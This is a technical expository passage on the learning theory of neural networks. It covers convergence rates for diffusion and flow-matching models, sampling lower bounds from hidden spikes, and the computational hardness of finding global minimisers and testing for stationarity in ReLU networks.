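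Low-dimensional inputs, unlike an unknown direction, do not give networks an advantage in the exponent. Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026) note in *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* that kernel estimators and Gaussian process regression also reach minimax rates that depend only on the intrinsic dimension. These methods average over nearby points, which are more numerous on a low-dimensional set.

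### Densities that factorise

The analogue of a sum over small groups of variables, for a whole distribution, is a density of the form

p₀(x) = exp(Σ_J f_J(x_J)),

where each f_J is a β-smooth function of at most d* of the d variables. A Markov chain, in which each variable depends directly only on the one before, is an example with d* = 2. Fan, Gu and Li (2025), in *Optimal estimation of a factorizable density using diffusion models*, prove that a diffusion model estimates such densities with an error of

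n^(−β/(2β+d*)), up to logarithms,

in total variation, the integral of |p̂ − p₀|. This is the minimax rate. For β = 2, d* = 2 and d = 100 it is 0.01 at a million observations, compared with 0.77 for a general 2-smooth density. The network is an ordinary fully connected one with no information about which variables interact.

Diffusion models are trained by least squares rather than by maximising the exact likelihood. Training adds Gaussian noise of varying strength to the data, and the network learns the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. Sampling starts from pure noise and uses the learned score to remove the noise gradually. Because the true score is unknown, the network is trained to predict −ξ/σ_t from X_t and t, where X_t = m_t X₀ + σ_t ξ is a noisy data point with noise ξ. The expected loss differs from the expected squared error in the score by a constant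 that does not depend on the network, so the true score minimises both. The analysis is therefore closer to regression than to the Wong–Shen theorem.

Adding noise destroys the factorisation. In a Markov chain, x₁ gives no further information about x₃ once x₂ is known, but it does if only a noisy version of x₂ is available. With very little noise the density still nearly factorises, and with a lot of noise it is so smooth that dimension hardly matters. Fan and colleagues show that between these extremes the score is a composition of functions that are either extremely smooth or depend on few variables. They assume that the density lies between two positive constants on the whole cube, which rules out data on a low-dimensional surface.

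### Flow matching in 2026

Like the neural ODEs described earlier, flow matching fits a velocity field that carries noise to data, but it uses regression instead of likelihood. It draws a noise point X₀ and a data point X₁, forms X_t = (1 − t)X₀ + tX₁, and trains a network to predict X₁ − X₀ from X_t and t.

*Flow Matching under Noisy Latent Structure* (Hao and Ji, 2026) studies data of the form X = g(U) + σξ, where U has d* coordinates, g is β-smooth and ξ is Gaussian noise in all d dimensions. The squared error of the velocity falls as n^(−2β/(2β+d*)), and the 2-Wasserstein error of the generated distribution falls as n^(−β/(2β+d*)). For β = 2, d* = 4 and a million observations, the second rate is 0.032 for any d, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof divides the latent cube of U, rather than the space of X, into cells and converts an error in g into an error in the velocity.

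The noise level σ must stay fixed as n grows. Small errors in a velocity field can grow along the path by a factor of up to the exponential of the field's accumulated slope, and Hao and Ji bound that slope only by a multiple of 1 + 1/σ². At σ = 0.1 the factor could be of order e¹⁰⁰. The formula for their network class also includes σ, so the estimator requires a known noise level.

Chakraborty and colleagues assume only that the data lie in a cube, and require no density, smoothness or manifold. They bound the Wasserstein error by a multiple of n^(−1/s) + n^(−1/2) for every s above a measure of intrinsic dimension that largely ignores regions of negligible probability. For data on a 10-dimensional manifold, the first term of this bound is about 0.25 at a million observations, and halving it takes about a thousand times as much data.

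A random draw from the training set attains the same rate. The velocity field that the network approximates in this proof is built from the training points, so a perfect fit would reproduce slightly blurred copies of them. The theorem therefore does not distinguish a model that generalises from one that memorises. The required network size also depends strongly on d. For the straight-line path above, with d = 784 and intrinsic dimension 10, the prescribed number of weights is about n^1338.

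In an accompanying experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues generated images with a pre-trained image model, letting either 10 or 100 of its 128 latent coordinates vary, and trained flow-matching networks on 1,000 to 10,000 of these images. The networks trained on the 10-coordinate images scored consistently better on a standard measure of image quality, and the gap widened slightly with more data. This supports the prediction that distributions with fewer latent dimensions are easier to learn, but it does not test the exponent in the error rate.

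*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that Kunkel and Trabs (2025) obtained minimax rates, up to logarithmic factors, for flow matching on manifolds that a single coordinate system can describe.

### Exact minimisers and assumptions that are hard to check

All the network rates in this section concern exact minimisers of a training loss, or networks whose loss is almost as small. Fan and colleagues and Hao and Ji define their estimators as minimisers, and Chakraborty and colleagues call their bounds "optimization-agnostic". This matters especially for hidden structure, because choosing among 10⁷⁸ pairings adds little statistical error, but that doesn't imply that the right one can be found with little computation. Some rates that depend on a manifold's dimension do hold for gradient descent, but they don't establish that training finds hidden structure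 in the target.

The assumptions about inputs can be partly tested because inputs are observable. Jiao and colleagues repeat the arguments that small changes in brightness or contrast turn one valid image into another, and that uniformly random pixels almost never form a meaningful picture. These arguments and the estimates of 9 to 43 make low dimension plausible, but the theorems often require stronger assumptions. *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds* (2026), for instance, assumes a compact, infinitely smooth manifold without boundary and a density bounded away from zero on it. Image brightness has a minimum and a maximum, which suggests that a set of images has a boundary. Independent sensor noise in each pixel also makes the support full-dimensional, which favours models like that of Hao and Ji.

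Compositional structure is harder to check because the true function is unknown. Schmidt-Hieber calls it conceivable that many problems where networks do well have this form with small t_i. Smoothness is an essential part of the assumption because Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that every continuous function on the cube is a composition of one-variable functions and additions, but the one-variable functions need not be smooth. A learning curve cannot show whether the structure is present either, because an exponent of 2/3 arises whenever β equals the number of relevant variables. That exponent fits a 2-smooth function of two variables as well as a 100-smooth function of a hundred.

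## Approximation rates that no method can reach from samples

Compositional structure and low-dimensional inputs can explain why a network of moderate size might approximate the truth well. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, prove that the existence of such a network does not by itself make a function easy to recover from data. Their limits hold for every method, including the global maximiser, whatever its computing power.

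The data are exact values f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) of the unknown function, at points that the method chooses, at random or otherwise. This is easier than learning from noisy observations, so any limit that holds here also holds with noise. Information-based complexity studies such problems, asking how accurately a given amount of data can determine an unknown quantity. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, survey its results on recovering functions.

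### Functions that small networks approximate well

For a fixed exponent α, a function f on the cube [0,1]^d, with values between −1 and 1, belongs to the class if for every N some ReLU network with at most N non-zero weights differs from f by at most N^(−α) at every input. The networks' weights may grow no faster than N^θ, up to logarithms, and each network may have at most ℓ weight matrices, which means at most ℓ − 1 hidden layers. Grohs and Voigtlaender call the set of all multiples of these functions a neural-network approximation space.

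Counting parameters suggests that n exact values determine a network with about n weights and so give an error of about n^(−α). This reasoning is correct for polynomials. A polynomial with N coefficients can approximate a β-smooth function to within about N^(−β/d), and by a classical result, n exact values are enough to recover the function to within about n^(−β/d).

For networks it fails. Call the largest error at any input the uniform error. If ℓ is at least 3, the best exponent that any method can guarantee for it is

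(1/d) · α/(α + γ), with γ = θℓ + ⌊ℓ/2⌋,

where ⌊ℓ/2⌋ is ℓ/2 rounded down. This is below 1/d however large α is, and it is zero if depth may grow without limit. For the average squared error, the best exponent lies between α/(α + 1) and 1 + 2α/(α + γ), so it never exceeds 3.

Take ten inputs, α = 4, weights of bounded size (θ = 0) and three hidden layers (ℓ = 4), so γ = 2.

| Error measure | Rate | Data needed to halve the error |
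|---|---|---|
| Uniform, if n values were as good as n weights | n^(−4) | 1.2 times |
| Uniform, best possible | n^(−1/15) | 32,768 times |
| Squared, if n values were as good as n weights | n^(−8) | 1.1 times |
| Squared, limit for any method | n^(−7/3) | 1.3 times |
| Squared, least squares with noisy values | n^(−8/9) | 2.2 times |

The rate in the last row comes from balancing approximation error against sampling error as described earlier, here N^(−8) + N/n. It is slightly faster than the n^(−4/5) that Grohs and Voigtlaender prove for exact values. With noise of fixed variance, no method can estimate even a constant with a squared error below order 1/n. The squared-error limit therefore adds almost no further restriction for noisy regression, and least squares over such a class comes close to the best possible rate. The limit matters when the values are exact, for example when a simulation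 produces them. Uniform error is a much more serious problem, because even its best possible rate is extremely slow.

### A spike between the sample points

The proof places a narrow spike where the method takes no samples. The spike is built from tents, where a tent is Yarotsky's tooth function narrowed to reach zero at a distance 1/M on either side of its centre. A spike in d variables is the sum of one tent per variable, minus d − 1, clipped to lie between 0 and 1.

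With two inputs, M = 10 and a spike centred at (0.5, 0.5), the tents at (0.52, 0.47) are 0.8 and 0.7, so the spike has height 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5 there. At (0.52, 0.62) the second tent is zero, so the sum minus one is negative and clipping sets it to zero. The clipping needs a second hidden layer, which is why the theorem requires ℓ ≥ 3. Grohs and Voigtlaender leave open whether the uniform limit also holds for one hidden layer.

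The rest of the argument is a matter of counting:

1. Divide the cube into at least 2n equal cells. Each sample point lies inside at most one of them, so at least half are empty. With ten inputs and a million points, eight divisions per side give about a billion cells. At least 99.9% of them are empty, although each is an eighth of the cube wide.
2. Pick a cell at random and put a spike of height h in it, pointing up or down with equal probability. If the cell is empty, every observed value is zero.
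3. The method then returns the same function for both directions. The two spikes differ by 2h at the centre, so the error there is at least h on average.
4. The cell is empty with probability at least one half, so the expected error is at least h/2, and some target in the class is at least this hard.

Choosing each new point based on earlier values does not help, because all the values are zero until a point lands on the spike.

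It remains to find how tall a spike the class allows. Each weight matrix can multiply the slope of a network by N^θ, and every second one can also add up N terms, so a network with N weights has a slope of at most about N^γ. A spike of height h has slope hM, so a network can produce it once N^γ reaches hM. Smaller networks must still approximate the spike to within N^(−α). They can do this by outputting zero, provided that h is at most N^(−α). Both conditions hold with equality at N = M^(1/(α+γ)), which gives

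h = M^(−α/(α+γ)).

Since M is about n^(1/d), this is the exponent in the theorem. A simple method attains it by sampling f on a regular grid and returning a small network that nearly matches the sampled values. Two small networks that nearly agree on the grid cannot differ much between grid points, because their slopes are limited.

About m bits are enough to describe any function in the class to within m^(−α), up to logarithmic factors. A spike can be described by little more than its position, width and height, but point values are a poor way to find these because the spike is zero at nearly every point.

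The constant in the bound is tiny, however. In the example with ten inputs, the network that Grohs and Voigtlaender construct for a spike has at least about 210 weights, and with α = 4 the cap of N^(−α) keeps the spike's height below 210^(−4), about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The theorem shows that very high uniform accuracy is out of reach, but it does not show that a million points would leave a noticeable error.

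### Weight size and depth

The number γ measures how steep the networks in the class can be. Steeper networks can produce taller spikes of a given width, so a larger γ slows the guaranteed rate. The table keeps ten inputs and α = 4.

| Weight matrices ℓ | Largest weight | γ | Data needed to halve the uniform error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bounded | 1 | 5,800 times |
| 4 | Bounded | 2 | 33,000 times |
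| 10 | Bounded | 5 | 5.9 million times |
| 4 | Grows like N | 6 | 34 million times |
| 10 | Grows like N | 15 | 2 × 10¹⁴ times |

Restricting depth and weights has limited benefit. Even with γ = 1 and an arbitrarily large α, halving the error requires more than 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data. Grohs and Voigtlaender add that the conclusion is qualitatively the same if the sum of squared weights is limited, as weight decay does.

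Depth matters even more for units that output the square of a ReLU. For these, *Sampling Complexity of Deep Approximation Spaces* (2023) gives upper and lower bounds on the exponent, with a multiple of 2^ℓ − 1 in place of γ. The bounds differ, but together they imply that the exponent is at most 8/d for any α.

### Other error measures and neural operators

Grohs and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to a whole family of error measures. The L^p error is the p-th root of the average of |error|^p. It is the root-mean-square error for p = 2, and it approaches the uniform error as p grows. For networks with weights of size at most 1 and ℓ ≥ 3, they prove that the exponent for the L^p error is at most

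1/p + (1/d) · α/(α + ⌊ℓ/2⌋).

The first term comes from the volume of an empty cell, which is about 1/n. A spike of height h in such a cell has an L^p error of about h·n^(−1/p).

For squared error in the example, this raises the lower bound on the error from n^(−7/3) to n^(−17/15), which is fairly close to the n^(−8/9) that least squares attains. The bound improves because the hidden function has a different shape. The 2021 proof for squared error used ridges that vary only with the first input. About 2n of them have to fit side by side, so each is very thin and therefore low. A cubic cell of the same volume has sides of about n^(−1/d), which is much wider, so it can hold a taller spike. It is an open question whether the second term could be smaller or vanish.

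The same paper covers neural operators, which are networks that take a function as input, such as the initial state of a physical system. A function has infinitely many coordinates, so the argument applies to d of them for every d, and the second term disappears. The exponent is then at most 1/p, however well small operator networks approximate the target. For the uniform error over a compact set of input functions, no power of n is attainable. The theorems cover two common designs, deep operator networks and Fourier neural operators. The L^p version assumes that the inputs vary independently in infinitely many directions, so it does not apply to inputs that a few numbers describe completely.

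### Explicit sample sizes

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, avoid hidden constants by taking as targets all the functions that a network of fixed size represents exactly. If the networks have L weight matrices, width up to 3d and weights of size at most c, then a uniform error of 1/1024 requires at least

2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

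point values. For d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, this is about 10¹⁶⁰, although the network has only 11,116 parameters. Part of the number reflects scale, because the class contains functions with values above 10¹³ while the accuracy is absolute. But the underlying bound still gives about 10¹¹⁵ for an error of 1, so spikes of ordinary height cause most of the difficulty.

Their upper bound has the same ε^(−d) dependence on the accuracy ε, and comes from a method that essentially looks up the value at a nearby sample point. For uniform accuracy, knowing that the target is a network therefore helps little more than knowing how steep it can be. For average squared error, however, a number of samples polynomial in d is enough.

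In 8,640 training runs, Berner and colleagues trained networks with one or three inputs to match target networks with random weights, using between 100 and 100,000 exact values of the target. In the hardest one-dimensional case with 100 values, the largest error was 0.0027 and the root-mean-square error was 0.00039, because the target had narrow spikes between the sample points. Such spikes can therefore occur in random networks as well as in specially constructed ones. However, the spikes were small, and the runs do not show how much of the error came from information missing from the samples and how much from imperfect training.

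### Smaller classes that avoid the limit

All these theorems concern the worst function in a large class, and a given target may have no hidden spike. Berner and colleagues leave open whether the bad case is typical. Grohs and Voigtlaender conclude that their findings "disqualify" deep learning where high uniform accuracy is needed and all one knows about the target is that networks approximate it well. The limit applies to every method on the same class, so switching to a classical numerical method would not help without further knowledge of the target, such as its smoothness. The limit would also remain if training always found the global maximiser, so it is separate from any limit specific to gradient descent.

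Knowing that a function varies in only one unknown direction is not always enough to avoid the curse of dimensionality. Least squares over networks can estimate such a function at the one-variable rate in squared error. For the uniform error, however, *The recovery of ridge functions on the hypercube* (2019) proves that deterministic methods still suffer from the curse of dimensionality on some classes of these functions. The proof uses a direction in which no sample point lies far out, and a function that is nonzero only at the far end of that direction, so the function is zero at every sample point.

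*Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, November 2026) gives a much more favourable result for networks of one fixed architecture with P parameters and the smooth activation function tanh. The parameters must lie in a bounded set that stays away from degenerate ones, such as those with two identical units in a layer. For almost every choice of 2P + 1 sample points, there is then a constant δ > 0 such that any two networks in the set that differ by at most e at the sample points differ by at most e/δ anywhere on the domain. The network in the set that best fits the sampled values therefore has a uniform error of at most 1 + 2/δ times the smallest possible in the set. For a network with 11,116 parameters, this is 22,233 sample points.

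This is possible because a tanh network that is exactly zero on a region is zero everywhere. A spike made from tanh units therefore has tails that reach every sample point, and the spike can be detected from their exact values. The tails can be extremely small. For example, tanh(100(x + 0.01)) − tanh(100(x − 0.01)) is a bump at zero with a height of about 1.5, but at x = 0.5 its value is about 5 × 10⁻⁴³. In double precision, both terms at that point round to 1 and the computed difference is zero. The constant δ may therefore be very small, and the theorem gives no estimate of it.

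*Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (2026) studies tanh networks whose values are known only to limited precision. Under suitable assumptions, the L^p error of every method is again at least a multiple of n^(−1/p). This bound holds up to a sample size that can grow exponentially with the depth of the network. Grohs and Trödler also prove that a form of gradient descent recovers the parameters from exact values if it starts close enough to them, but they do not show how to find such a starting point.

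## Why the global maximiser is hard to compute

Hidden spikes limit what any method can learn from a sample. Computing the global maximiser from a given sample is a separate problem, which arises even in a network with one unit (neuron) and a single weight.

### One neuron and two observations

Take f(x) = max(0, wx) and two observations, (1, 1) and (−1, 2). If w is positive, the network outputs w at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1. If w is negative, it outputs 0 at x = 1 and −w at x = −1. The total squared error is therefore

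(w − 1)² + 4 for w ≥ 0, and 1 + (w + 2)² for w ≤ 0.

It has a local minimum of 4 at w = 1 and a global minimum of 1 at w = −2, with a peak of 5 between them at w = 0.

For positive w the gradient is 2(w − 1). With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent from w = 0.5 moves to 0.6, 0.68, 0.744 and so on towards 1. For any step size η up to ½, each step multiplies the distance to 1 by 1 − 2η, so w stays positive. Gradient descent reaches the worse minimum from every positive start and the better one from every negative start. Under Gaussian noise of variance 1, the average log-likelihood at the worse minimum is 0.75 below the maximum, and further training does not reduce this optimisation error.

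If a loss is convex, any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. Here the gradient is zero and the curvature is 2 at both minima, so no measurement close to w = 1 can show that a better weight exists. One has to solve the cases w ≥ 0 and w ≤ 0 separately, which is easy because each is convex, and compare the results. The two cases differ in the neuron's activation pattern, the set of observations on which the neuron is active.

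With d inputs and n observations, one neuron has on the order of n^d activation patterns. The best exact method cited in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) is an algorithm by Arora, Basu and others that tries every combination of patterns for the k neurons. Its running time is of order 2^k·n^(dk), times a polynomial. For two inputs and 1,000 observations, 2^k·n^(dk) is two million for one neuron and about 10⁶³ for ten.

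### Puzzles written as training data

NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in time polynomial in the length of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-hard problems, an assumption written P ≠ NP. To prove that training is NP-hard, researchers translate a problem already known to be NP-hard into a training set that the network can fit only if the problem has a solution.

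*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) considers a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron. The inputs are binary, and each neuron compares a weighted sum with a threshold. The paper proves that deciding whether any weights classify all the training examples correctly is NP-complete.

Their puzzle, set splitting, is to divide a set into two parts so that no subset on a given list lies wholly in one part. Suppose the set is {1, 2, 3} and the list contains {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The training set has one negative example for each element, with a single 1 in that element's position. The positive examples are the origin and one point for each listed subset, here (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1).

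The division into {1, 3} and {2} solves the puzzle and gives the weights for the two hidden neurons. One accepts an input if −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ > −½, the other accepts it if 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ > −½, and the output is positive if both do.

Conversely, suppose a network of this form classifies every example correctly. Put each element in a part according to which hidden neuron rejects its example. If all the elements of a listed subset were in one part, the same neuron would reject all their examples. Adding the inequalities for those rejections shows that it would also reject the subset's own example, which is positive, so every listed subset must be split. Six more examples, using three extra inputs, force the output neuron to combine the hidden neurons as this argument requires.

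### Hardness for ReLU networks

In *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) studied squared-error training of sums of k ReLU neurons with output weights ±1 and no bias terms. Finding the best fit is NP-hard even for a single neuron. Coming within a certain factor of the smallest error is also NP-hard, and this factor grows with the size of the data.

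One neuron is easy to train if it can fit the labels exactly. Its weight vector w must satisfy w·x = y for every positive label and w·x ≤ 0 for every zero label, which is a linear program. With noisy labels, it is no longer clear on which observations the neuron should be active. Training a network of k neurons is NP-hard for every fixed k ≥ 2, even if such a network can fit the labels exactly. In that case the smallest error is zero, and so is any multiple of it, so an algorithm that guarantees an error within a fixed multiple of the smallest would have to find an exact fit.

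In these problems the network has one output, so rescaling can make every output weight +1 or −1, and the remaining problem is convex when the activation patterns are known. With two outputs, each hidden neuron has two output weights, and rescaling can set only one of them to +1 or −1, so products of unknown weights remain.

Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) prove in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* that deciding whether a network with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden ReLU layer can fit the data exactly is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class of such problems, ∃ℝ, contains NP, and most researchers expect it to be strictly larger. A 2021 version of *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* had proved the result for specially designed architectures and conjectured it for fully connected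 ones.

Some training sets with whole-number data can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights, which a computer cannot store as finite decimals. Rounded weights may fit almost as well, but Bertschinger and colleagues know of no proof that this puts approximate training in NP.

### Few inputs do not make training easy

Froese and Hertrich prove that training is NP-hard even with only two inputs if the number of neurons can grow, although the exponent dk in the running time of the exact algorithm suggests that it might be easy in low dimension. Their proof uses flat-topped ridges, each made of four neurons, that rise from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0. About 30 data points, plus two for each additional option, force a ridge to point in one of a finite number of directions, and the direction encodes a choice in a logic puzzle.

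They also show that training four neurons to zero error is W[1]-hard in the input dimension d, which is strong evidence that no algorithm runs in time polynomial in n with an exponent independent of d. Both results are for zero error, so the same limits apply to algorithms that guarantee only a fixed multiple of the smallest error. Training is easier if the data have an exact fit and the network's function must be convex. The running time is then 2^(O(k²d)) times a polynomial.

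### Number length, easy cases and network size

Requiring weights to be rational numbers of limited length avoids the problem of irrational weights. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove in *Why ReLU?* that, under this restriction, training ReLU networks of any depth is NP-complete and computing an exact gradient takes polynomial time. With polynomial activations such as x², finding the lowest loss of a deep network is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem. Even computing a single chosen bit of the gradient is #P-hard.

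Gradients are harder to compute with squaring layers than with ReLU layers because squaring lengthens numbers far more quickly. Thirty squaring layers turn 3 into a number with about 512 million digits. Rounding the activations to a moderate number of bits makes computing a gradient easy again. The hardness proof for training uses an artificial loss.

*New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2023) shows that exact training also takes time polynomial in the amount of data for any fixed architecture in which each hidden neuron feeds at most one other neuron, even with several layers and outputs. The paper converts any other fixed architecture into one with the same depth and at least the same expressive power that can be trained in polynomial time, for example by making a separate copy of a neuron for each neuron it feeds. The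 degree of the polynomial grows with the network, so the result is of little practical use for large networks.

Choosing the network size optimally is also hard. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Lee, 2026) shows that finding the smallest number of hidden neurons needed to approximate a given target network to a given tolerance is NP-hard in every fixed input dimension, including one. The convergence theorems described earlier do not need this number, because they set the network size with a formula in n, β and d.

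### Checking for a stationary point

A zero gradient does not guarantee a global minimum, so one might check only that training has reached a stationary point. For a smooth loss, this only requires computing the gradient. A ReLU loss has kinks, where the gradient does not exist. The usual substitute is the Clarke subdifferential, the set of all limits of gradients at points approaching the given point, together with their weighted averages. A point is Clarke stationary if this set contains zero.

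In the example with one neuron, the gradient approaches −2 as w falls to 0 and approaches 4 as w rises to 0. The Clarke subdifferential at w = 0 is the interval from −2 to 4, which contains 0, so w = 0 is Clarke stationary although it is a peak.

Tian and So (2025), in *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions*, prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a point is even approximately Clarke stationary, both for piecewise affine functions and for the training loss of shallow convolutional networks. For piecewise affine functions, it is also hard to check whether a point is a local minimum.

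Writing a function as a difference of two convex functions and subtracting their subdifferentials can produce false stationary points. For example, the function x equals max(0, x) − max(0, −x) and has slope 1 everywhere. At zero, the two parts have subdifferentials [0, 1] and [−1, 0], whose difference is [0, 2]. This interval contains zero, so the method wrongly identifies x = 0 as a stationary point.

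For two-layer ReLU networks with fully connected layers, the shortcut is correct if no d + 1 observations lie on a common hyperplane. Data with a yes/no feature usually violate this condition, because at least half the observations share one value of that feature and so lie on a common hyperplane, though a weaker condition may still hold.

When a network has few weights, testing whether a point is stationary could still be feasible by enumeration. In *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, Ye (2026) shows that for an important class of piecewise-affine functions, the running time is the input length raised to a power proportional to the number of weights. Under an assumption about finding cliques in graphs, no algorithm can make this power grow more slowly.

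Training almost never lands exactly on a kink, so Tian and So also give a method to search for a nearby stationary point. It uses the exact test as a subroutine, so it is fast only if the exact test is.

### Which assumptions still hold

Some of these papers also estimate how slow training must be, using stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. The best known is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time at least 2^(cn) on some puzzles with n variables, for some fixed c > 0. Ye reports that OpenAI refuted ETH in 2026, and that Vassilevska Williams and Zamir refuted a precise hypothesis about the time needed to find k mutually connected vertices (a k-clique) in a graph. A weaker version of the clique hypothesis, which requires only that the exponent grow in proportion to k, has not been refuted.

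P ≠ NP is not affected, because an algorithm can be faster than 2^(cn) for every c and still be slower than any polynomial. But two lower bounds of Goel and colleagues have lost their support. They concern the time needed to come within ε of the smallest average squared error when the weights are bounded:

- For data that the network can fit exactly, the bound rests on a stronger form of ETH, which is false if ETH is.
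- For one neuron and arbitrary labels, it rests on the hardness of finding dense subgraphs in graphs with N vertices and a bounded number of edges at each. A logic formula with a number of variables proportional to N can express this problem, so the new algorithm for logic puzzles refutes this assumption too.

| Finding | Assumption behind "no fast algorithm" | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NP-hardness of training (Blum and Rivest, Goel and colleagues, Froese and Hertrich) | P ≠ NP | Not refuted |
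| Hardness for two outputs (Bertschinger and colleagues) | P ≠ NP | Not refuted |
| Four neurons, growing dimension (Froese and Hertrich) | W[1]-hard problems have no fixed-exponent algorithm | Not refuted |
| Running time in the dimension (Froese and Hertrich) | ETH | Refuted, though the weaker clique hypothesis may be enough |
| Running time for accuracy ε (Goel and colleagues) | Strong form of ETH, or dense subgraphs | Refuted |
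| Running time of stationarity tests (Ye) | Weaker clique hypothesis | Not refuted |

### Wide networks are easier to fit

A second neuron can remove the trap in the first example, because max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x) fits both observations with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2. Gradient descent from small random weights finds an exact fit unless all the weights start with the same sign. With k neurons, they do so with probability 2^(1−k), which is about 0.2% for ten neurons.

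With as many neurons as observations, computing an exact fit is easy for any data without contradictory labels:

1. Choose a random direction and project every input onto it, which almost surely gives n different numbers.
2. Sort them, and let each neuron switch on just below one of them.
3. Set the output weights in order. Each new neuron corrects the output at its own observation and does not affect the earlier ones.

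For the two observations above, this gives 2·max(0, x + 2) − 5·max(0, x), which equals 2 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) shows that training a network with two hidden ReLU neurons is NP-hard, but that a randomised algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time when there are as many neurons as observations.

For noisy data, such a fit reproduces the noise. The theorems that limit the number of parameters instead cover networks with far fewer neurons than observations, with about 1,000 parameters for a million observations in the running example. The hardness results apply whenever there are fewer neurons than observations, so these theorems assume an exact maximiser where finding one can be hard.

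### Convex reformulations of two-layer networks

Theorems that limit the size of the weights allow any width. For one hidden layer, the minimiser of squared error plus weight decay attains the minimax rate, as Yang and Zhou proved. Pilanci and Ergen showed in 2020 that one can compute this minimiser by solving a convex problem:

1. List every activation pattern that a neuron can have on the data.
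2. For each pattern, introduce one weight vector for a positive output weight and one for a negative output weight. Require each to produce that pattern, which is a set of linear inequalities. The network's predictions are then linear in these vectors.
3. Replace weight decay with a penalty proportional to the sum of the vectors' lengths, which is equivalent by the rescaling argument given earlier.
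4. Minimise, and turn each non-zero vector into one neuron.

In the example, with half the squared error as the loss and a penalty strength of 0.1, the two patterns give separate problems with solutions 0.9 and −1.9. The resulting network has two neurons and an objective of 0.29, while the best network with one neuron has an objective of 0.695. Solving the convex problem also determines the number of neurons, and at most n + 1 are needed. It therefore does not contradict the hardness of training a network with a small, fixed number of neurons.

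The difficulty is the number of patterns. Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, estimate this number at about (n/r)^r, where r is the rank of the data matrix. This is polynomial in n for fixed dimension, but a million observations of four inputs and a constant can have up to about 8 × 10²² patterns. With 300 observations of ten inputs, the convex problem has about 30¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ variables. In their experiment at that size, about 30 randomly sampled patterns were enough to optimise the objective well.

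They prove a guarantee for this random sampling when the inputs are independent Gaussians and n is a fixed multiple of d. With high probability, the objective is at most C√(log 2n) times the true minimum, for some constant C. The required number of neurons is the larger of two quantities, the number in the optimal solution and 320(√(n/d) + 1)²·log(n/δ), where δ is a probability of failure. For n = d = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the second quantity is about 14,700, which is more than the number of observations, so the saving begins only with larger samples.

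A guarantee of this kind is also too weak to preserve the convergence rates. At n = 10⁶, √(log 2n) is about 3.8, so if the best network has a mean squared error close to a noise variance of 1, the guarantee allows an error of about 3.8 even if C = 1. To preserve the rate in the running example, the excess over the best network's error has to be about 0.001.

Kim and Pilanci extend the guarantee to gradient methods by also assuming that fewer than half of the random initial activation patterns change during training. They checked this assumption on random data and on handwritten digits. It depends on how training proceeds, so one cannot verify it from the data beforehand.

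Sparse weights also reduce the number of patterns, as *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) points out. With 10,000 observations of 100 inputs, there are up to about 10²⁴⁰ patterns, but at most about 10⁸ if each neuron uses only two inputs.

A convex problem can still be hard to solve. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) gives an exact convex form for more general networks, but the difficulty moves into a constraint that is hard to check. *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) does something similar for deep networks without activation functions, though their optimum was already easy to compute by reduced-rank regression, which finds the best linear map of limited rank.

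### Worst cases and typical training

NP-hardness means that no fast algorithm succeeds on every training set. The hard training sets in these proofs encode logic puzzles, and nothing suggests that data from a smooth function plus noise do the same. Proving that training is hard on randomly drawn data takes different arguments and assumptions. Some special cases are provably easy. Kim and Pilanci cite polynomial-time algorithms that recover a network from its labels when the inputs are Gaussian. Bertschinger and colleagues compare training to placing guards in an art gallery, a geometry problem that is also ∃ℝ-complete but that specialised heuristics solve well in practice.

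The theorems about convergence rates also hold for estimators that come within a small additive error of the optimum. For k neurons with bounded weights, Goel and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within ε of the smallest mean squared error in time 2^(O(k⁵/ε²)) times a polynomial, which is polynomial in the size of the data for fixed k and ε. But to preserve the rate for β = 2 and d = 4, ε must be of order n^(−1/2), so 1/ε² is of order n and the running time is exponential in the sample size n. Froese and Hertrich expect their proofs to extend to suitable forms of additive approximation, but leave this open.

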